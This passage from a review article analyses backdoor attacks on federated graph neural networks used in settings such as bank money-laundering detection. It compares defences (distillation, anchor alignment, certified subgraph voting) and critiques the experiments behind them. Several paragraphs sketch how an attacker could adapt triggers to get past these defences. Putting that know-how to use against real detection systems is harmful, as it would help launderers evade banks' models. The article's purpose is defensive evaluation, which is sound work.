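| Motif | 62 | 11 | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| UGBA | 88 | 33 | 59 | 50 | 4 |
| Opt-GDBA | 71 | 48 | 37 | 52 | 2 |

MultiKD had the lowest rate in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. Its clean accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 75% for the undefended models.

Some of the attack success rates are too low to be explained by removing the backdoor alone. Against Opt-GDBA on NCI1, the repaired model classified 69.4% of clean graphs correctly, yet gave the target label to only 0.11% of triggered graphs. NCI1 has two classes of nearly equal size. If the trigger no longer had any effect, a success rate of 0.11% would mean that the model almost never gave the target label to graphs of the other class. An overall accuracy of 69.4% would then imply that it classified only 39%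 of target-class graphs correctly. Alternatively, the trigger may still have an effect but now push graphs away from the target class. Results for the same graphs without the trigger would show which explanation is correct.

The results on the AIDS dataset are more convincing because ordinary errors are rare there. UGBA's success rate fell from 89.5% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99.4%, which it could not have done if the model had stopped predicting the target class.

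When clients had different data, MultiKD still cut Opt-GDBA's success rate from 71% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 65% to 60%, whereas it was 70% with FedTGE. That ten-point gap is large for a two-class task, though *MultiKD* describes its accuracy as slightly below FedTGE's in some cases. The paper suggests that disagreement among the teachers affects what the student learns.

### What removes the backdoor?

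Distillation never exposes the student to a trigger, so nothing in the loss directly penalises its response to one. The backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes to the model. The ablation shows which parts of the loss contribute to this. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent. On PROTEINS and DD, the last row matches the main results for Opt-GDBA.

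| Parts of the loss | NCI1 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and attention maps | 61 / 26 | 63 / 43 | 67 / 35 |
| Labels and layer relations | 63 / 18 | 65 / 14 | 63 / 15 |
| All three | 62 / 2 | 69 / 1 | 75 / 7 |

Both parts seem to be necessary, but it is hard to see why the layer relations on their own do better than attention. The relations are calculated from the attention maps, so a student that matched a teacher's maps exactly would also match its relations. The relations also contain much less information. In a model with three layers, they are three different numbers per graph, while the attention maps have three numbers for every node.

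The ablation also lacks a run that trains on the labels alone. *MultiKD* states that training on the labels is not enough to eliminate a backdoor, but ten passes over the clean graphs in every round might already weaken it considerably. The NCI1 results also raise a question, because the complete method has a clean accuracy of 62% in the ablation and 69% in the main results.

In another test on NCI1, the researchers varied the server's share of the test set from 1% to 9%, or about eight to 74 molecules. More clean data reduced the attack success rate only slightly. According to *MultiKD*, a few clean graphs are enough because they act as anchors that steer the student away from suspicious patterns. But eight molecules can't represent the variety of the 4,110 in NCI1, and a bank's customers are probably more varied still. Another possible explanation is that the particular graphs matter little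 and almost any further training with this loss disrupts the backdoor.

Using every client as a teacher gives an attacker a second way to influence the model. A malicious client's parameters enter the average, and its attention maps then help determine how the server corrects that average. The attacks in these tests did not exploit this, but an attacker could train a model to produce misleading attention maps on clean graphs while still classifying them correctly.

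### Repair by the honest clients

A server can't run MultiKD if it has no clean data or if secure aggregation hides the individual models. GBHinder, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, has each honest client repair the global model during its own training. Ordinary training on clean graphs does little, because its loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a trigger that never appears in those graphs.

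Each client therefore keeps the model it trained the last time it took part and uses it as an "anchor". A client taking part for the first time trains a clean model on its own data instead. GBHinder computes attention maps for both the anchor $h$ and the current model $w$, with more weight on nodes that have many neighbours. It then makes each layer of the current model resemble the layer before it in the anchor:

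$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \big\lVert \psi(F_h^{\,l}) - \psi(F_w^{\,l+1}) \big\rVert$$

Here $F^l$ contains the internal states at layer $l$, and $\psi$ turns them into a normalised attention map. The idea is that message passing amplifies a trigger from one layer to the next, so tying deep layers to the anchor's shallower ones interrupts the amplification. A second penalty discourages large differences between the internal states of neighbouring nodes.

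The anchor has to change as the global model improves, but without absorbing the backdoor. After each pass over its data, the client randomly adds and removes edges in some of its graphs and measures how far the current model's output on the altered graphs lies from the anchor's output on the originals. If this distance is $\delta$, the client updates the anchor as follows:

$$h \leftarrow a\,h + (1-a)\,w, \qquad a = 0.9\,\big(1 - e^{-10\,\delta}\big)$$

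With $\delta = 0.01$ the anchor keeps 9% of its old parameters, and with $\delta = 0.3$ it keeps 86%. The protection is weaker than these figures suggest, because even if $a$ stays at its maximum of 0.9, only 35% of the original anchor is left after ten passes. The next time the client takes part, it uses its latest local model as the new anchor, so one failed repair could compromise the next.

In the main tests on whole graphs, every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against GBHinder, and Opt-GDBA succeeded 2% to 7% of the time. When nobody attacked, GBHinder lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The ablation, run against Opt-GDBA on NCI1, includes the baseline missing from *MultiKD*. With ordinary training, the attack succeeded 87% of the time. Adding the penalty on neighbouring nodes cut this to 41%, adding the alignment instead cut it to 29%, and adding both cut it to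 7%.

The attack success rate also depended on which layers were aligned. It was 17% when each layer was aligned with the same layer of the anchor. Aligning each layer with the anchor layer three steps earlier left the rate at 48% and reduced clean accuracy from 80% to 58%.

The global model became less safe as Zhu and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 50%, because those clients don't apply the defence. The models that honest clients had just trained remained resistant. An honest bank would therefore be safer using its own repaired copy than the final average, although it would lose whatever the last round of averaging added.

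Zhu and colleagues also strengthened UGBA by including the alignment loss when optimising its triggers. This attack succeeded 4% to 19% of the time with the defence and only 38% to 69% without it, so the extra constraint itself limited the attacker. A harder test would let the attacker search for triggers in an honest client's repaired model.

The main drawback is computing time. With the default settings, each client's work took 8 to 20 times as long as in ordinary training. Sampling fewer edges and graphs reduced this to about four times as long, but the attack's success rate in that test rose from 5–12% to 18–22%.

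These results do not independently confirm those for MultiKD. The two papers share three authors, and several of their results match to two decimal places. For Opt-GDBA on DD without a defence, both report a clean accuracy of 71.34% and an attack success rate of 78.53%. But according to the stated defaults, one experiment used GCN with triggers of about 85 nodes, and the other used GIN with triggers of three nodes. Such different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so at least one description is probably wrong.

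### After the repair

A low attack success rate shows that the tested triggers no longer work, but some of the backdoor may remain. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which does not concern graphs, cites evidence that existing repair methods do not fully remove backdoors. It considers an attacker who tries to reactivate what is left without access to the repaired model's parameters. An attacker in a federation has the advantage of access to those parameters, because the server sends the repaired model to every client.

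Even removing every trace of the backdoor might not stop NI-GDBA, which doesn't need a backdoor. GBHinder resisted that attack, but *MultiKD* mentions it only as related work.

### Splitting the graph and voting

The certified defence of Yang and colleagues leaves the backdoor in the model but limits a trigger's effect at test time. It divides each graph into $T$ subgraphs, classifies each one with the same model, and returns the label with the most votes.

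A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. This number determines which of the $T$ subgraphs receives each node's features and each edge. Suppose $T$ is 30 and the hash of account A's identifier is 7,342. Dividing by 30 leaves a remainder of 22, so A's features go into subgraph 22. If the hash of the pair A–B is 5,019, the payment between them goes into subgraph 9. Subgraph 9 can show that the two accounts are connected, but it must not contain A's features, or a change to them would affect more than one subgraph.

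The assignment depends only on identifiers, so an attacker can't move a node to another subgraph by changing its features. Because the subgraphs don't overlap, every changed node or edge affects exactly one of them.

Let $y$ be the winning label with $T_y$ votes and $z$ the runner-up with $T_z$. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins. The certified perturbation size, the largest number of changed nodes and edges for which the prediction is sure to stay the same, is

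$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}[y \text{ before } z] - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The proof is short. Suppose an attacker changes $m$ nodes and edges in total. At most $m$ subgraphs differ from before, and the model gives the same answer on all the others. So $y$ loses at most $m$ votes and $z$ gains at most $m$. In the worst case, $y$ has $T_y - m$ votes and $z$ has $T_z + m$. Label $y$ still wins if

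$$T_y - m > T_z + m,$$

or if the two sides are equal and $y$ comes first. Since votes are whole numbers, both cases amount to $2m \le T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}[y \text{ before } z] - 1$. Dividing by two and rounding down gives $m^*$. A label with fewer votes than $z$ can't do better, because it starts further behind. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, so no larger number is possible without further assumptions about the model.

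The proof does not depend on how the model was trained or what the trigger looks like. It holds even if every client was malicious, and it applies to both a planted backdoor and an adversarial change found after training.

### How many votes a trigger can change

A trigger that covers four existing nodes can make ten changes, by altering the features of all four nodes and the edges between all six pairs. For the prediction to be safe, $m^*$ must be at least 10, so the true label needs a lead of at least 20 votes, or 21 if ties go against it. With two classes and $T = 30$, the lead is always an even number, so the true label needs at least 25 of the 30 votes, or 26 if ties go against it.

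The table gives the votes needed for other triggers, assuming two classes. The larger number applies when ties go against the true label.

| Nodes in the trigger | Possible changes | Votes needed with $T=30$ | Votes needed with $T=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 21 or 22 | 31 or 32 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 or 26 | 35 or 36 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 or impossible | 40 or 41 |

More subgraphs make it easier to reach a given size, because ten changed votes are a smaller share of 50 than of 30. The guarantee cannot cover the combined triggers of a distributed attack. Eight local triggers with four nodes each can make 80 changes, so even a unanimous vote would need at least 160 subgraphs.

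The bound is also useful to a bank that receives a graph and doesn't know whether someone has tampered with it. Adding or removing a four-node trigger takes at most ten changes. So if the bank calculates $m^*$ for the graph it received and gets at least 10, no four-node trigger can have altered the prediction. The bank could accept such predictions and send the rest to investigators.

### How many predictions the guarantee covers

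Certified accuracy at size $m$ is the share of clean test graphs for which the vote is correct and $m^*$ is at least $m$. On BITCOIN at size 13, Yang and colleagues report 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50.

A model that labelled every BITCOIN graph lawful would have a certified accuracy of 50% at any trigger size, because no trigger could change its answers. The certified accuracy with 30 subgraphs is lower than this, and with 50 subgraphs it is only slightly higher.

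The small size of the graphs may be part of the reason. A BITCOIN graph has about 15 nodes, and if it has about as many edges, there are about 30 items to distribute. About 36% of the subgraphs would be empty if there were 30 of them, and about 55% if there were 50. An empty subgraph contains no information about the transactions, so the model probably gives the same answer for nearly all of them. With 50 subgraphs, those votes alone would decide the majority in a typical graph. One class would then be easy to certify, and the other would rarely win. The 58% must include some graphs from both classes, because neither class makes up more than half of the total, but the 44% could all come from one class. Separate figures for each class would show whether this happened.

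On other datasets, certified accuracy against 20 changes was close to the model's accuracy without an attack in some cases and moderately lower in others. Certifying a prediction against 20 changes takes at least 40 subgraphs, even if they all produce the same prediction.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the model on subgraphs, since a model trained only on whole graphs may do badly on them. The effect on certified accuracy was mixed. Many subgraphs contain too little information to justify the label they inherit from the whole graph, and training on these may mostly add noise.

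For money laundering in particular, splitting the graph removes much of what makes a graph model useful. Suppose a launderer sends money around a circle of five accounts. The circle stays intact only if all five payments land in the same subgraph. With 30 subgraphs, the chance of this is about 1 in 810,000. The vote is then based on single accounts and isolated payments, which a bank could classify without a graph.

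### What zero attack success means

Yang and colleagues also ran the voting scheme on graphs with Opt-GDBA's triggers. They report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of zero and conclude that the defence fully mitigates the attack, but this result covers only the triggered graphs they tested. The proof doesn't protect graphs with a smaller $m^*$, so a different trigger could still change the answer on those graphs.

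Opt-GDBA may be a weak test of the voting defense, because its generator learns patterns that work on whole graphs. Splitting the graph scatters a four-node trigger over as many as ten subgraphs, each of which gets a single edge or one node's features. An attacker who knew about the defense could train the generator on subgraphs instead, so that each fragment of the trigger works by itself. The trigger could still change at most ten votes, but that would be enough to change the prediction wherever the true label's lead was small.

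An attacker could also reduce that lead during training. If malicious clients taught the model to misclassify sparse fragments, its accuracy on whole graphs might hardly change, but the vote would become unreliable. The proof would still hold, but it would certify fewer correct predictions. Honest clients could detect this by measuring the vote's accuracy on their own labelled graphs, not just the model's.

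The voting defence gave much less protection in later tests. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Opt-GDBA succeeded against it 74% of the time on NCI1, 35% on PROTEINS, 62% on DD and 37% on AIDS. The rates in *MultiKD* are too similar to these to count as independent confirmation. Ordinary errors could explain part of the rates on the first three datasets, where the vote's accuracy on clean data was between 60% and 68%, but they can't explain the 37% on AIDS, where its accuracy was 95%.

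These figures don't contradict the proof. If the triggers had three nodes, as Zhu and colleagues state, each could make at most six changes. A success rate of 37% would then mean that at most 63% of the attacked graphs had a correct prediction certified against six changes. It is less clear whether Zhu and colleagues tested the same defence. They call it GNNCert, the name of a related method for ordinary graph models, and they followed that method's set-up when measuring computing time. Reporting the number of subgraphs and the certified accuracy alongside the success rates would make the two sets of results comparable.

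### New accounts and poisoned training data

The calculation above assumes that a trigger alters existing nodes, but a launderer who opens three accounts adds new ones. According to *AGNNCert* (2025), which proposes a certificate for arbitrary changes to a graph, GNNCert can't defend against added nodes. The federated version could have the same problem, depending on how it builds the subgraphs. If every subgraph lists all of the graph's nodes and leaves out the features assigned to other subgraphs, one new account would appear in all 30 and could change every vote.

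Voting at test time also does not keep poison out of the model. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends voting to training. It splits every training graph into $S$ subgraphs by hashing and trains $S$ separate classifiers, one on each group of subgraphs. If the poisoning alters only a few of these classifiers, the majority prediction stays the same.

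This would be difficult to use against malicious clients. A client that changes one graph's label puts a false label into all $S$ groups, and the attackers in most of these experiments relabel a large share of their graphs. Federated training would also average the malicious clients' parameters into every classifier, so the attackers could alter all the classifiers at once.

Even the test-time guarantee protects only those who use the voting scheme. The server can't build the vote into the global model's parameters, because whoever classifies a graph has to split it and count the votes at that point. If one honest bank uses the scheme and another runs the same model on whole graphs, a launderer with accounts at both could use the trigger at the second bank.

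## Why do studies disagree about the same attack, and what do they show about real systems?

Studies of the same attack can disagree because researchers change many settings at once, including the model, the data and the length of training. Yang and colleagues reported that Opt-GDBA, which learns its trigger, succeeded on 78% or 86% of triggered graphs in DD, a protein dataset. When Liu and colleagues reran it for *Hide and Find*, it succeeded on 3%. Neither result is a good guide to how the attack would perform against a real group of banks, because the simulated clients held very few graphs and usually included several colluding attackers.

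### How the two experiments differ

The rerun used the same malicious share as the original, 20%. Opt-GDBA also did badly on a set of Ethereum fraud graphs (16%) but well on Gossipcop (94%). The original experiments did not include either dataset, so only the DD results can be compared directly.

| Setting on DD | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 950, averaging 208 nodes | 1,178, averaging 284 nodes |
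| Clients | 40, half of them in each round | 10 |
| Malicious clients | 8 | 2 |
| Poisoning rate | 50% | 10% |
| Rounds | 200 | 40 |
| Model | GIN | GAT |
| Trigger size | 4 nodes, or at most 5 | A tenth of the nodes, about 28 on average |
| Features changed on trigger nodes | Any | A tenth, if the limit applied to every attack |
| Clean accuracy under attack | 72% | 65% |
| Attack success rate | 78% or 86% | 3% |

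Zhu and colleagues' rerun, described earlier, used GIN and a 50% poisoning rate, as in the original, and got 79% on DD. This suggests that the settings matter more than chance or an error in the original code.

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers counted successes. Yang and colleagues write that they put triggers into all test graphs, and about half of the DD test graphs already had the target label. If those all counted as successes, the rates on the other graphs were about 56% and 72%. But the weakest attack in the same paper scored 18% on DD, which would be strange if half the graphs automatically counted as successes. The gap is more than 50 points whether or not those graphs counted.

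### What could explain the gap

The lower poisoning rate alone does not explain why the attack failed in the rerun. Yang and colleagues also tested Opt-GDBA on DD with four malicious clients among 40 and a poisoning rate of 10%, and it still succeeded 74% to 77% of the time. If they split the 633 training graphs evenly, each client had about 16, and the four attackers together poisoned about six. The two attackers in the rerun would have poisoned about 19 graphs and had twice the weight in the average.

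The number of clients probably didn't matter much either. In the original experiments, the success rate on DD stayed between 76% and 81% with 20 or 60 clients. The rerun's triggers were also larger, which should have helped the attacker.

The model and the length of training are more likely causes. In the rerun, the model's clean accuracy on DD was 65%, compared with 59% for always choosing the larger class. A model that has barely learnt its main task may not have learnt the trigger either. Random triggers and GTA also failed on DD, with success rates of 1% and 6%. A model that is wrong about a third of the time would normally put more graphs than that in the target class by mistake, so these models probably chose that class very rarely.

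The choice of graphs may also have affected the results. If the original 950 graphs are a subset of the full dataset, the 228 left out average about 600 nodes. Some layers of Opt-GDBA's trigger generator are as wide as the number of nodes in the graph, so very large graphs require a larger generator, which is harder to train.

A poorly trained generator could also explain the Ethereum result. GTA succeeded 99% of the time there with the same malicious share and poisoning rate, so dilution can't explain Opt-GDBA's failure. Each node in that dataset has 5,000 features, and the generator has six layers that each turn 5,000 numbers into 5,000 others, for a total of 150 million weights. Each malicious client had only about 20 poisoned graphs to train them on. On DD, NI-GDBA searched the finished model and succeeded 59% of the time, so the model had weaknesses that a generator could find.

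The original result with a single malicious client is surprising because that client would have poisoned only one or two DD graphs, which could hardly plant a strong backdoor in a model trained on 633. This adds to the earlier doubt about how much of the attack's success came from poisoning.

### An older attack that nearly matches the newest

GTA is a 2021 attack designed for training on a single dataset. In *Hide and Find*, which introduces the FedShift attack, GTA's success rate came within one percentage point of FedShift's on five of the six datasets when 20% of clients were malicious. The exception was DD, where FedShift succeeded 88% of the time.

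GTA also did better than Opt-GDBA on all six datasets. Yang and colleagues based Opt-GDBA's edge and feature design on GTA but compared their attack only with random triggers, so their reported gain of 30 to 46 points is over a weak baseline. Their closest test to GTA was a version of Opt-GDBA with a learned shape and a random position, which reached 81% on BITCOIN.

Liu and colleagues found that FedShift and GTA performed almost equally well when the malicious share was 20%, but FedShift did better at 10% and 5% because dilution weakens GTA much more. A study that tested only the 20% share, as many do, would have missed this difference.

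These tests may have differed in more than the malicious share. On Gossipcop, the model's clean accuracy under NI-GDBA was 68% with a malicious share of 20% and 82% with a share of 10%. The attack can't have caused this difference, because NI-GDBA doesn't alter training.

### Coding errors and unequal comparisons

Reruns of attacks on federated learning with images have revealed errors that made the attacks look stronger. According to *BackFed*, most implementations add the trigger after rescaling the image's pixel values, although a real attacker could only alter the image before that step. The official code for one attack, A3FL, also allowed pixel values that no image could have. When *BackFed* corrected this, the attack became much weaker. *Neurotoxin*, the attack that hides its backdoor in rarely changed parameters, used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so its success rate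 may partly reflect memorised examples.

Work on graphs is no less prone to such errors, as the withdrawn claim about FLAME shows. The near-identical results for Krum and Bulyan in *Hide and Find* may be another example. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared these rules on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Clean accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, 81.1% with Bulyan and only 46.9% with Krum. These results support the suspicion that Krum broke some of the models in *Hide and Find*, and make it odder that Bulyan gave nearly the same scores there.

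A comparison can be unfair even when the code is correct. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of poisoning in federated learning, points out that most researchers test attacks and defences in isolation and with inconsistent settings. *BackFed* lists many of these differences, such as the number of attackers, the poisoning rate, how strongly clients' data differ, and whether the server gives larger clients more weight. Researchers have largely ignored one of the listed differences, whether the malicious clients share a single dataset, even though it strongly affects some attacks.

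Studies of distributed attacks are the best example of unfair comparison. In a separate review, *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) examined 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients, including the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. They found none that compared attackers using a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete trigger.

They then made that comparison in 875 training runs on images. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned the same amount. Extra attackers therefore probably also explain most of the distributed attack's lead in Xu and colleagues' graph experiments.

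Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart, in the four corners of the image, where the split trigger beat the complete one on three datasets. In the original image experiments, moving the pieces to the corners had made the attack mostly fail. These results may not conflict, because the new one compares two triggers with the same corner layout, and both could be weaker than a compact trigger. Splitting could still help on graphs, where the pieces often land far apart.

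The review contains at least one error. It lists Opt-GDBA among 12 studies that report no results after the attackers stop poisoning, but Yang and colleagues trained for another 200 rounds on clean graphs.

### Clients with eleven graphs

Most experiments on whole graphs use small public datasets. The six in Yang and colleagues' paper have between 188 and 4,981 graphs, and four of them have two classes. For MUTAG, the smallest, they tested on 63 graphs, so a single graph changes the success rate by 1.6 percentage points. *Hide and Find* also uses six datasets, all with two classes. The largest has 5,464 graphs, though the paper describes its datasets as large-scale.

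Dividing such datasets among clients leaves each client with very little data. The average client had 11 graphs in the BITCOIN experiments and six in the MUTAG experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 50 to 1,000 training examples realistic for a phone. On five of Yang and colleagues' six datasets, the average client had fewer than 50 graphs, while a real bank could have millions of customers.

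An honest client with 11 graphs gives the model little to learn from, which may make the backdoor easier to plant. An honest large bank would have many more patterns that resemble a small trigger, and it would train on them with correct labels. But a malicious bank could also poison many more graphs, so it isn't clear whether larger datasets would help the attacker or the defender.

The class balance is also unrealistic, since half of the graphs in the Ethereum and BITCOIN sets are fraudulent or unlawful. If one customer in 1,000 were a launderer, a malicious bank with 100,000 customers would have only 100 launderers to relabel as lawful. It could invent more, but a sudden excess of suspicious customers might affect its update. The honest model would probably also miss more launderers, which would raise the attack's apparent success rate even without a trigger.

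In almost all of these experiments, the attackers poison from the first round to the last. The federations are also small, with at most about 100 clients in the graph studies. Researchers who propose a method usually run the competing methods themselves, and no one checks that those methods got the best settings. Unequal tuning can matter a lot, since the effect of splitting became much smaller once Lian and colleagues tuned both versions equally.

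### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that poisoning experiments assume far too many malicious clients. They considered two kinds of federation. In one, the server picks a small fraction of thousands to billions of devices, such as phones, to train in each round. In the other, two to 100 institutions all train in every round.

Research on poisoning commonly assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a price of $25 per device, which would bring the total to more than $6 billion. They consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who only tamper with data, and 0.01% for those who also take control of the training software.

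At those levels, the tested attacks did little harm. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, tampering with data lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulating updates directly lowered it to 82.9%. With a robust aggregation rule, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most tests. In many rounds, the server picked no malicious devices.

These attacks were meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. To lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, an attacker has to outweigh the honest clients, who train on similar inputs with correct labels. Honest clients rarely see a backdoor's trigger, so they may do little to oppose it. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple relabelling can plant a backdoor even when the server uses a strong defence, although the same technique fails as an attack on overall accuracy. Their results therefore can't show that backdoors would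 fail when a realistic share of clients is malicious.

More recent backdoor tests haven't settled this. *BackFed* aims for practical conditions but still assumes that the attacker controls 10% of clients. Its largest federation has 660,120 clients, each a different user, so the attacker would control about 66,000 people's devices.

### When the clients are institutions

The limit of 0.1% makes no sense for a group of banks, because one bank is already 20% of a group of five and about 8% of a group of 13, the number of institutions in Swift's trial. It is more useful to ask how many institutions would cheat, since a malicious share of 20% means one dishonest bank in a group of five but eight colluding banks in a group of 40.

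Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such collusion unlikely because contracts bind the institutions, professionals maintain their software, and several institutions would have to risk legal action together. An outsider would have to break into a bank's systems and keep access throughout training. This argument is weaker for a single dishonest institution, or for an employee who edits their institution's training data without touching the software.

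Customers could also poison the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions in which a small percentage of customers each supplied up to 100 times as much data as an ordinary customer, all of it mislabelled. The mislabelled data had no effect on the model, whether the malicious customers were spread out or concentrated in a few institutions. The aim was again to lower overall accuracy. A launderer who wants to plant a backdoor would need only a few customers' worth of well-chosen transactions, but could not control the labels.

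A small group of institutions is, in one respect, easier to attack than a large group of devices. If every bank takes part in every round, colluding banks can always act together. But if four of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, all four take part together in only about one round in 19,000. Lian and colleagues report that *BackFed* attributes the weakness of distributed attacks under random client selection to this loss of coordination.

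For a group of institutions, one malicious client is the most plausible case, but the evidence on whether its attack would succeed is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a single attacker often succeeded among five clients but did worse than random guessing among 100. Opt-GDBA appeared to work with one attacker among 40, but it is unclear how much of its success came from poisoning. *Hide and Find* did not test a single attacker, since it always used at least two malicious clients.

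### Is anyone using federated graph learning?

Companies use federated learning for several products and services. Shejwalkar et al. and Zhang et al. both give the examples of next-word prediction in Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri, and credit risk assessment at the Chinese bank WeBank. Neither paper describes any of these as a graph model.

The evidence for graph models is weaker. Yang and colleagues write that Alibaba and Amazon "have deployed and open-sourced" federated graph learning frameworks, FederatedScope-GNN and FedML-GNN. They cite a research paper that presents FederatedScope-GNN and, for FedML-GNN, an Amazon blog post about health analytics with FedML, a platform that supports several data types, including graphs. These sources show that the software is available, but not that a company relies on a federated graph model for real decisions.

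The same paper lists disease prediction, molecular classification and recommendation as successful applications, but it cites only research papers for them. Xu and colleagues call molecular data divided among institutions a "paramount application", which explains why so many experiments use molecules but is not evidence that drug companies train such models together. In finance, the BIS and Swift trials used only artificial transactions.

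Researchers also ran the attacks themselves in the laboratory, using simulated federations and public datasets. Incident reports might not reveal much about real attacks. If a bank's model missed a money launderer, for example, the bank would probably attribute the miss to an ordinary error unless it had a reason to look for a trigger.
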